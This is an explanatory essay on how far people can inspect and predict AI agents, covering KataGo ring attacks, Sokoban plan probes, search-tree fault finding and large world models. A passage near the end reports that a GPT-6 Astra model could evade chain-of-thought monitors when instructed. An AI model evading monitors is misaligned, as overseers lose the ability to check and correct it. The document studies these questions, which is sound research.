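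Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to ring attacks. The researchers now suspect the training process, because a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exposes its weaknesses.

The rule about passing worked much better than any of these defences. It uses a precise concept from the rules of Go, territory that a player can't lose, and it completely stopped the attack it was meant for. This is some evidence for the third view, that people should use legible models to check what an agent does. But a similar rule for rings would have to determine when a ring is in danger, which KataGo's networks misjudge. Determining this exactly could take a lot of search in a complicated position.

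### Perfect chess from a table

A program can avoid learned values if it can work out every position to the end of the game. Chess programmers have done this for endgames, in which only a few pieces remain, by building databases called tablebases. *Learning to Play* describes the usual method, in which a program works backwards from every checkmate. The program marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until no more positions change, and the remaining positions are draws.

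A player with a tablebase looks up the best move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that tablebases play perfectly within their range, while ordinary chess programs usually offer no absolute guarantee about their moves. The drawback of tablebases is their size. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), all five-piece endings take up 7.05 gigabytes and all six-piece endings take up 1.2 terabytes, about 170 times as much.

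A tablebase is legible in all three senses. It is inspectable because anyone can say what an entry stands for, such as "White wins in 30 moves". It is predictable because anyone can look up the moves it allows. It is checkable because a short program can confirm that every entry agrees with the entries one move later, provided each entry records how many moves the win takes.

Yet *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that the correct line of play is sometimes highly "artificial", with counter-intuitive moves. The table proves that such a move wins, but the proof is a list of replies to everything the opponent might do, which may contain no general idea that a person could use elsewhere. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes a similar gap in ordinary chess programs, whose evaluations show which move they rate highest but not the ideas behind it. The paper also tested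 eight large language models as commentators and found that their explanations often relied on surface-level observations.

People can sometimes extract ideas from a table. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) presents tablebases for a Chinese board game with animal pieces. It turns the two-piece tables into decision trees, which show that parity (whether a number is odd or even) is important and that two-piece endings with equal material are never drawn. It leaves trees for larger endings to future work.

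People can trust a tablebase move without an explanation under the rules used to build the table, but an explanation becomes useful when the rules change. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A table built without this rule may list a position as won even though the win takes too long. A player who understood the winning idea might see how to speed it up. Otherwise, the player would need a new table. MYCIN's users had the same difficulty with its tetracycline rule.

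### Safe advice for pilots

ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers compute the advice in advance from a stated model of how aircraft move and stated penalties for outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. People can therefore inspect the model, the objective and the method of calculation.

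That doesn't show that the advice is always safe. Minimising average cost can mean accepting a small risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts, just as the delivery robot with w = 1,000 takes route A and breaks the hospital's limit. An inspector can work this out by hand for two corridors, but needs a computer to do it for a large table of advice.

Researchers have therefore tried to prove which advice is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of an earlier theorem about ACAS X, slightly simplified here:

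(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The condition L holds when the current advice will keep the aircraft apart without any further advice. The part in square brackets is a loop. In each pass, the system either issues new advice that satisfies L or leaves the old advice in place, then the pilot accelerates up or down, and then both aircraft move. According to the theorem, if L and some simple starting conditions hold, the aircraft will never collide, however many times the loop repeats.

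The theorem covers only advice that satisfies L. To apply it to the real system, someone has to check whether the advice in the table satisfies L, and reading the model and the costs isn't enough to tell. The proof also depends on assumptions, including one about how quickly pilots react. If the proof assumes that a pilot begins a climb of 10 metres per second within five seconds, a pilot who takes eight will be about 30 metres lower than the proof requires.

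The other pilot also adds uncertainty. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes their own choices and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. Like the delivery robot's stopping distance, safe regions proved this way don't depend on predicting what the other person will do.

### Objections to this evidence

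These examples come from games and narrow machines, so they show that failures of this kind can happen, but not how often they would happen in a hospital. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust agent, since the programs are far better than people and an opponent can only make legal moves. Their argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks, but most delivery robots will never face an opponent trained for thousands of hours to exploit them.

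A more serious limitation is that none of the learned agents had a causal graph. SCoBots represented objects but did not predict what they would do, and KataGo had the exact rules of Go built in. An agent that planned with a correct graph of Pong would predict the ball's path from the ball, so hiding the opponent's paddle would harm its play much less. This supports Ruthenis's proposal to combine a readable model with a hand-written search. However, KataGo does search with a correct model, and its mistakes come from the learned networks that make the search feasible.

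The results for KataGo suggest that more search reduces those mistakes, and the mistakes disappear if a program can calculate everything to the end, as in a tablebase. But the improvement in Go was slow and took a lot of computation, and more search can't help an agent that has no planner, such as the Pong agents.

Another reply is that legibility helped people find some of these failures. It did in Pong, where the decision tree gave Delfosse and colleagues the idea of hiding the opponent. Without it, they would have had to guess which of many changes to try. But the tree was a readable policy, and the readable objects alone had not revealed the problem. Kangaroo is better evidence for the first view, because a correct model and the scoring rules would have been enough to predict the problem there.

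### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would use agents that all have the same correct structured world model. Researchers could train 40 delivery robots in a simulated hospital and give half of them hidden shortcuts, such as slowing down for lights instead of people. All 40 would have to do equally well on ordinary trips. Some would plan every trip, and others would use amortised policies.

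One group of inspectors would see only records of ordinary trips. A second would also get the world model and the objective, and a third would get all of that plus readable versions of the policies and value functions. Each group would have to identify which robots had shortcuts and predict what each robot would do in an altered building. Guessing would classify about 20 of the 40 robots correctly.

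If the inspectors with the model and the objective did nearly as well as those who could read everything, the first view would be right about agents of this kind. If they did no better than those with only the trip records, the second view would be right. The result might well differ between the robots that plan and those that don't, which would show how much a legible model helps inspectors with each design.

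KataGo provides a second test for agents that search. Tseng and colleagues think a robust Go program may be possible, but probably only with significant design changes. If someone built one that used a practical amount of search, and new attackers given as much computing as its own training used couldn't reliably beat it, that would be good evidence that a correct model and a planner can make up for learned values that nobody can read.

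## What explicit plans reveal about an agent's next actions

In the experiment with 40 robots, some inspectors would see the world model and the objective, and others would see every part of the agent. An intermediate option is to show inspectors the agent's plan, which consists of the actions its planner currently favours and their expected results. The agent's values and search have already shaped the plan, so inspectors might be able to predict decisions from it without reading the networks that produced it.

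### Predicting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

The study used four trained agents. MuZero has a world model and plans with a tree search that its designers wrote. Thinker also has a world model, but learns how to plan with it. DRC has neither a world model nor a planner, though it solves more levels when given extra computing time before it moves, as a planner would. IMPALA also has neither, and shows no sign of planning.

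Chung and colleagues then trained a separate neural network to forecast each agent's next five actions. The forecaster received the current board and action and, in some tests, information from inside the agent. For MuZero, this was the line of play its search had visited most often. For Thinker, it was everything the agent had imagined before moving. For DRC and IMPALA, it was activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

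After training on 50,000 recorded transitions, the forecaster correctly predicted MuZero's whole sequence of upcoming actions 40 percent of the time without the plan and 87 percent of the time with it. If errors on different actions are independent, that is roughly 83 and 97 percent accuracy per action. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, access to the agent's activations helped moderately, perhaps because the activations contained plans or because they described the board in a form that was easier to learn from.

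The forecaster also predicted whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. Plans improved these forecasts, but activations didn't. The blue square had no effect on the reward, so DRC and IMPALA may have ignored it. Engineers can train a world model to track things the reward leaves out, which helps if a delivery robot's designers forget to penalise some kind of harm.

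These results don't show that a person could predict MuZero's actions. Anyone could read five actions off its favoured plan, but the 87 percent result came from a neural network trained on thousands of examples, which may have learned when MuZero tends to depart from that plan. The agent was also easier to interpret than the original MuZero, because Chung and colleagues gave it a model that predicts the visible board instead of hidden states.

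### Running the agent inside a world model

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues instead trained a world model that the agents did not use to choose actions, let each agent play five steps inside it, and gave the forecaster a record of what happened. Forecasts based on these records were better than forecasts for MuZero and Thinker based on their plans. The learned model was so close to the real game that the agents behaved almost identically in both.

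A good world model can make an opaque policy predictable, even if the policy doesn't contain the model. With a perfect model, people wouldn't need a forecaster, because they could watch the policy act in the simulation.

However, the model has to produce the same kind of input the agent normally receives. The delivery robot's graph contains only corridors, speeds and foot traffic, so if the robot's policy takes in camera images, an inspector can't run it inside the graph. A simulator that generated images would probably be another large neural network, and much harder to read than the graph. Chung and colleagues warn that their method may not suit cases such as self-driving cars, where realistic camera input is hard to predict.

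The model also has to be accurate, which Chung and colleagues made harder in three separate tests. They shrank the model, which then predicted that a box would pass through a wall. They randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves, which the model couldn't represent because it always predicts a single outcome. They also displayed the character up to one step from its true position. Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they relied on plans than on simulations. Results were mixed for forecasts about the blue square. These tests used only one trained agent of each type, so they are less reliable than the main results.

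Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can choose sensible moves without predicting every detail of the future, but that an agent in a distorted simulation behaves strangely because it sees boards unlike any it trained on. If so, a plan can be a good guide to what an agent will do even when it is wrong about what will happen as a result. An inspector who reads the delivery robot's plan might correctly learn that it will turn into corridor B, but wrongly conclude that the corridor is empty.

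### Looking for mistakes in search trees

People may be able to spot such errors if they can see the predictions behind a plan. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this with an agent that plays Tug of War, a strategy game they built inside StarCraft 2. Each player has a base in each of two lanes. Every 30 seconds, the players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along the lane and attack. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins.

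The agent represents the game in a form that people can read, including the health of each base and the number of troops of each type in each part of a lane. One neural network predicts the next state. Another ranks the available actions and estimates the chance of winning. The agent looks two decisions ahead, first comparing 20 of its own actions with 10 of its opponent's, then five with three. That makes

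20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000

predicted end states for a single decision, and a game can have up to 40 decisions.

The software's three main developers and two people who had designed the agent spent about four hours in total inspecting these trees from 13 games the agent had lost. Their interface first showed the line of play the agent expected, and they could open others to compare. They learned little from early decisions because the agent gave most actions a similar chance of winning. They learned more from decisions just before the estimated chance of winning fell sharply, and from those where the estimates varied widely between actions.

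The inspectors found several errors in the network that predicts the next state. In one tree, a damaged base regained health, which is impossible in the game. In another, the opponent had two units called immortals but no building that could produce them. In a third, the number of troops in the bottom lane depended on what the players bought for the top lane.

Lam and colleagues also found errors in the agent's estimates of who would win. Two almost identical lines of play led to similar positions, but the agent predicted it would win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other. Elsewhere, the agent predicted that its own base would be destroyed, but kept searching as if the game had continued and still estimated some chance of winning. They note that this could also count as a fault in how the planner builds the search tree.

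Once the inspectors could describe an error, they could write a script to look for more cases. One script searched every tree from six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of those games, the agent had expected a base to recover just before losing.

This is good evidence that readable states help people find faults in a model and, to some extent, in a value function. These errors were not necessarily obvious from the agent's final action. But the inspectors had built the system and knew which games it had lost. Lam and colleagues compare searching such large trees without guidance to looking for a needle in a haystack. Nobody had a full list of the system's flaws, so the share the inspectors found is unknown.

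The same group later developed a tool for testing an agent's predictions more systematically (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond Value*). Users can write general rules to search for suspicious predictions or to check that something stays the same when it should. The tool helped users find previously unknown flaws.

### How many mistakes people miss

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, measured how well 65 people could find faults in the Tug of War agent's trees. All of them had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, they examined two decisions, each with five known bugs. Half of the ten bugs were in the predicted states and half in the estimates of who would win. The researchers based the bugs on errors the agent had made, and exaggerated some that were hard to notice.

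About half the participants could search however they liked. The others had to work through the tree one row at a time and answer set questions about each problem they found. This routine was adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews, in which soldiers discuss what happened in an exercise and why.

| | Free search | Structured review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
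| Share of the ten bugs found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The routine nearly tripled the share of bugs that people found and helped with both types. AIhub quotes Alan Fern, one of the researchers, as saying that the wide variation in success among unguided reviewers suggested a structured process was important.

Even with the routine, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs. They had up to 40 minutes per decision, and the interface showed only five of the 20 actions the agent had considered. The low share of correct reports is less worrying than it looks, because some reports may have described real weaknesses that weren't on the list. The researchers had told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one.

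Participants also predicted what the agent would buy next, but did so before seeing its tree for that decision. The study therefore shows how well people find faults in a plan, but not whether reading the plan helps them predict the agent.

### Plans inside networks with no planner

DRC has no explicit planner to inspect, but researchers have found plans in its activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that DRC would store two facts about the future for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either value could also be "never".

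They looked for these facts with linear probes, which are classifiers too simple to solve the puzzle themselves. Each probe took the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for a square and predicted up, down, left, right or never. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had probably computed much of the answer already.

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though one was sometimes missing. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions improved, which suggests that the network was using the time to refine its plan.

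Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that the agent uses these numbers. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. For each answer k, such as "left", a probe has a vector wₖ that points toward that answer. They added it to the network's numbers g for a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Each intervention wrote "never" along the short route and a direction that led onto the long one. It succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives average success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

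| Layer | Agent's route: probe, random | Box's route: probe, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6%, 33.7% | 56.2%, 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1%, 29.8% | 72.7%, 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8%, 27.8% | 80.6%, 4.1% |

The agent therefore acts on something close to the plan that the probes read. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan in another network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold parts of the plan directly. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means the plan includes pushing a box right from that square.

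Erasing what these 59 plan channels stored from earlier steps reduced the rate at which the network solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels to make the agent take a different next action. This worked 86.3 percent of the time with the channels for box movements, compared with 82.5 percent for a probe. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2 percent compared with 20.7 percent. They conclude that the probes partly relied on channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't affect the agent's behavior. The success rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because Bush and colleagues counted whole routes in specially designed levels,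 while Taufeeque and colleagues counted single actions in ordinary play. In many of those actions the agent was pushing a box, and the channels for its own movements had little effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues could read the network's plan, which let them work out much of how the network builds it. Some weights extend a route by one square in the direction of travel, and so amount to part of a world model that nobody designed. When a route runs into a wall, the same weights erase it by carrying negative values back along it. Other weights make competing routes suppress each other until one remains.

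Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the network finishes connecting it first. The channels don't record how long a route is, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. Because training deducted 0.1 points for each step, someone who watched the agent might conclude that it had learned to value short routes. The difference does little harm in Sokoban, but an inspector could miss this kind of fact by looking only at finished plans.

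Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four other networks. Still, Sokoban is a favourable case, because the network stores information about each square in a matching position. Even so, the researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

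AI systems may eventually do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it formed plans, without giving them internet access or the answers. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8 percent of 11 findings from the paper by Bush and colleagues. They were better at finding information with probes than at changing the network's behaviour, and they missed that it searches from both ends. The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, but that can't explain the whole result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings.

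### Reasoning written in words

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. This chain of thought is the closest thing many of them have to an explicit plan, and anyone can read it. But the agent's design doesn't guarantee that the text includes everything that affects its next action. Unlike MuZero, whose search determines its move, a language model can decide partly through activations that never appear as words.

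Written reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

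That finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model hid its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thought the risk might mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. An agent can therefore behave better on average while its written plans become a worse guide to what it will do.

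### What a plan leaves out

Even a plan that the agent follows exactly may not show why the agent preferred it. The Tug of War trees partly show why, because they include the alternatives. In one decision, the agent gave its preferred line an 88.8 percent chance of winning and its fourth choice 84.0 percent. An inspector can see how close the choice was and which enemy base the agent expected to destroy. But the tree doesn't show how the neural network arrived at those percentages. MuZero's favoured line of play likewise ends in an estimate from its value function.

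Two agents with the same plan can act differently when circumstances change. Suppose two delivery robots both plan to take route B, but one would give up 3,000 seconds to avoid an injury and the other only 1,600. An inspector who reads their plans will correctly predict both trips if nothing changes. But suppose a cleaner's trolley adds ten seconds to route B. For the first robot, route B now scores 103 and route A still scores 120, so it keeps to its plan. For the second, route B scores 101.6 and route A scores 92, so it switches to route A, which is more dangerous.

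An inspector who can run the planner can add the trolley to the graph and see what each robot would do, without knowing how either one values an injury. But the inspector still has to think of adding the trolley, and anything else that might change a robot's choice.

A planning agent may also abandon its plan without any obvious change in its surroundings. MuZero searches again before every move, and Chung and colleagues point out that the new search may favour different actions from the old one. If each action remained as predictable as in their five-step test, and errors were independent, a forecast of 20 actions would be entirely right only about 57 percent of the time.

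Replanning also complicates Vendrov's suggestion that people could inspect each plan and stop the dangerous ones. If the delivery robot replans every second, someone would have to approve 90 plans for one trip along route B. Engineers could make the robot keep to an approved plan for ten seconds at a time, but it would still have to be allowed to stop whenever somebody stepped out in front of it.

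## Whether people can inspect models with thousands of entities

The delivery robot's building has so far had only two or three corridors, and an inspector can take in a graph of that size at a glance. A real hospital has hundreds of staff, patients, beds, doors and lifts, so a world model of all of them could contain thousands of entities. Even if every name in such a model were clear and every arrow correct, it would be of little use to an inspector who couldn't read through it.

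### How the work grows

Suppose an inspector wants to check every pair of entities to see whether one affects the other. With n entities, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

The table shows how long this takes at ten seconds per check. It includes groups of three because some things do harm only in combination, such as a fast robot, a wet floor and a patient on crutches.

| Entities | Pairs | Time for pairs | Groups of three | Time for groups of three |
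|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | under 8 minutes | 120 | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 4,950 | 14 hours | 161,700 | 449 hours |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 1,390 hours | 166,167,000 | about 462,000 hours |

In a model with 1,000 entities, inspecting every pair would take one person about 35 weeks of full-time work, and inspecting every group of three would take more than 200 years.

The inspector could save most of this time by checking only the arrows in the graph, but would then overlook any that somebody forgot to draw. If each of the 1,000 entities has one property, and each property has two direct causes, there are 2,000 arrows, which would take less than six hours to check. A missing arrow means that one thing has no direct effect on another, and that can also be wrong. To find such errors, the inspector has to consider the pairs without arrows, which are nearly all the pairs.

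The arrows need numbers too. If a property and its causes can each be only true or false, the model needs a probability for every combination of the causes' values, which is four probabilities for a property with two causes and 1,024 for one with ten.

In practice the work may be lighter, because large models usually repeat rules. If 400 doors follow the same rule, the inspector can read it once. People can also dismiss many pairs immediately, since a linen cupboard in the basement is unlikely to affect a lift on the other side of the building. However, engineers are most likely to have forgotten an arrow in the pairs that nobody stops to think about.

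### When a small neural network is easier to follow

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He bases this on simulatability, which requires that a person could work through the whole model by hand in a reasonable time. People can disagree about what is reasonable, but Lipton thinks human abilities are so limited that the disagreement spans only a few orders of magnitude.

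A person could calculate the output of a neural network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output by hand in a few minutes, because it has only 19 parameters. A graph with 1,000 true-or-false properties, each with two causes, contains about 4,000 probabilities, which is too many for anyone to work through in one sitting.

But the three hidden units might not stand for anything, while an inspector could look up the meaning of each number in the graph. A large graph can fail Lipton's test and still be readable one part at a time. Lipton also warns against reading parts in isolation. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the link between vaccination and flu risk might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. The effect of speed on collisions in the robot's graph might also change if the engineers added a property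 for wet floors.

Lipton also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed for one prediction. In a balanced decision tree with 50,000 endpoints, reaching any endpoint takes about 16 yes-or-no tests, so an investigator could trace the decision that led to an accident quite quickly. An inspector trying to rule out accidents beforehand would have to consider every branch, or have a program do it.

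### Experiments with small models

Some evidence suggests that people would accept a small opaque part in exchange for a shorter model. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) reports a survey in which people rated how easy several predictive models were to understand. They rated a model with six readable components and a black box that supplied 10 percent of the prediction as easier to understand than a fully readable linear model with 14 features. Their ratings fell when the black box supplied 40 percent. However, these ratings measured how easy the models seemed, and people can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do.

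*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, some people got a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, while others got one that used eight features. Some could see the weight the model gave to each feature, and others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any differences in behaviour came mainly from how the researchers presented the models.

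People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but it came out the same way in a second experiment with lower prices.

Visible weights also made people worse at spotting a serious error. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but disappeared again when a message told people the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues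 suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

They also point out that they designed the trap by reading the weights. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and made up an apartment that would expose this. Someone who studies a readable model to break it may therefore learn much more than someone who has it on screen while doing another job.

The number of features may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected how well people could tell which of two models was more accurate. That might be because comparing models doesn't require people to keep track of every weight.

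Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured the effect of explanation length more directly. They gave people lists of rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one experiment, the lists had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer a question correctly. At that rate, a list of 1,000 lines would add about 17 minutes to every question, though a trend over ten lines may not continue to 1,000.

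Longer lists had no clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this was because they had asked people to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed only the 367 of the 900 recruits who had got the practice questions right and had not taken very long breaks. The type of question affected accuracy more. People were less accurate at saying whether an answer would change if one fact changed than at working out the answer itself. Inspectors need to ask many questions of the first kind, such as whether the robot would still be safe if a door were shut.

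### Approving rules that allow failure

People must approve a verifier's safety specification, and Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found in *STL* that people do this badly even when the specification is short. They tested 62 people on rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. The rules governed a blue team in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, against opponents that did not move. A set of rules was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that some plan could obey them and still lose.

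On average, people answered 13.6 of 30 questions correctly, or 45 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have scored about 50 percent. People approved too readily, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan without considering other plans that met the same specification.

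Neither translating the formulas into English nor presenting them as decision trees significantly improved the results, though people preferred the English. People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and found none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

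The study shows that people can struggle with specifications far smaller than a hospital would need. The length of the rules had no significant effect, but the longest had only 49 symbols, so the study doesn't show how inspection gets worse as models grow.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, reports an average of 65 percent. Active learning, a standard teaching method, made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Professional auditors with more time and better tools might do much better than the people in these studies, most of whom were new to the task. Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures apply to real robots, but they do show that people can miss what a specification permits even when it is called readable.

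### XCON's 6,200 rules

The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called XCON to work out from a customer's order which cabinets, cables and devices the computer needed and how they fitted together. Like MYCIN, XCON consisted of if-then rules that a person could read one at a time.

XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that the system grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. As the number of rules grew about eightfold, the number of pairs that might interact grew from about 281,000 to more than 19 million.

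XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But DEC found it increasingly hard to change, and developed a new rule language called RIME for its successor. Yen, Juang and MacGregor explain in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that large rule-based systems often don't specify what each rule is for, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify. DEC could therefore check XCON's results against real orders long after the whole system had become hard to follow.

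XCON also shows that an inspection can go out of date. An auditor who spent ten minutes on each of the 6,200 rules would have needed about half a year of full-time work. In that time, DEC would have changed about a quarter of the rules, including some the auditor had already approved.

A causal graph should be easier to maintain than XCON, because its arrows show which properties directly affect each other. In a large set of rules, one rule can affect another through any fact that both use, even if nobody wrote down the connection. But a hospital also changes as staff move, wards close and builders block corridors, so an inspector would need to know which parts of an earlier inspection were still valid.

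### Graphs drawn from a neural network

Researchers have also tried to read large causal graphs that nobody designed. In March 2025, Anthropic published work on attribution graphs. Each graph shows which features inside a language model contributed to its response to one prompt, and how those features influenced each other. Anthropic's researchers said that understanding a graph took them a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words, and that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

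If each graph took three hours, analyzing 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours and produce about 250 satisfying explanations. Inspecting a structured world model should take less time per node, because its engineers have already named everything in it, while Anthropic's researchers had to work out what the features stood for. But an attribution graph covers only one response, and an inspector of a world model wants to know about every situation the agent might face.

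### Keeping only the causes of one harm

One way to reduce the work is to look only at the parts of the graph that can affect a particular harm. Starting from the injury variable, the inspector follows the arrows backwards to its direct causes, then to their causes, and ignores everything else. Programmers call a similar technique slicing. If every node has two causes, the number of nodes within d steps of the injury is at most

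2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1

If each node has two causes, a slice that goes five steps back contains at most 63 nodes, which form 1,953 pairs. Inspecting every pair for ten seconds would take less than five and a half hours. A slice that goes eleven steps back contains up to 4,095 nodes, so it could include all of a 4,000-node graph. With three causes per node, it could do so in eight steps.

These are upper limits, because many harms share causes and each node counts only once. A slice would stay small if most injuries in the hospital depended on the same few things, such as speed and visibility, but it would grow quickly if almost everything in the building eventually affected how crowded the corridors were.

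An inspector can shorten the slice further when the robot measures something directly. If the robot counts the people in the corridor before it sets off, the chance of an injury on that trip may no longer depend on why they are there. The inspector can then ignore shift patterns and visiting hours, unless these affect injuries in another way. For example, staff might be slower to step aside at the end of a shift. The count must also be accurate, because a faulty sensor could make those causes relevant again.

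Dropping arrows on the grounds that their effects are small is riskier. Suppose the inspector ignores any cause that adds less than 0.0001 to the chance of injury. A hundred causes that each add 0.00009 would together add about 0.009, nearly twice the hospital's limit of 0.005.

Slicing also can't find missing arrows. If the engineers forgot that floor cleaning makes the robot skid, floor cleaning won't appear in the slice, and the inspector may conclude from this that it is harmless. A smaller graph only makes it easier to check the causes that somebody thought of.

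### Groups and coarser models

Engineers could also organise the model so that people never have to think about many things at once. Suppose a hospital's 1,000 entities form groups of ten, each covering one bay. Ten bays make up a ward, and ten wards make up the hospital. An inspector would first check the ten entities in each bay, then treat each bay as a single entity when checking its ward, and each ward as a single entity when checking the hospital. This makes 111 sets of ten, with 4,995 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, the inspection would take just under 14 hours, instead of the 1,390 needed to check every pair among the 1,000 entities.

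This works only if entities in different groups affect each other solely through the properties of their groups. A fire door in one ward might lock a lift in another, and an inspector who saw only summaries of the two wards would miss it. To rule out such connections, somebody would have to check the 495,000 pairs that the grouping was meant to let inspectors skip. Engineers can sometimes prevent these connections by design, for example by putting the doors and the lifts on separate networks. A program can also check the model for arrows between the wrong groups, but it can't detect real connections that the model omits.

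People would also have to learn what the groups mean. Lage and colleagues found that people took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a list of rules defined a named concept for a combination of conditions than when it repeated the conditions in full. The researchers had expected the names to help. Each new concept, named or not, added about six seconds. But these lists contained at most five concepts, and people used each list for only a few questions. A ward is a familiar concept that an inspector can use hundreds of times, so naming it is much more likely to be worth the effort.

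A coarser model goes further by omitting details. Engineers could replace 300 individual people with a single figure for foot traffic. That would leave much less to read, but it could hide danger. Suppose the chance of injury on route B is 0.0005 on most trips but 0.0105 on the 5 percent of trips made when a children's clinic is closing. The average is 0.001, well within the hospital's limit, even though the trips at closing time carry more than twice the permitted risk.

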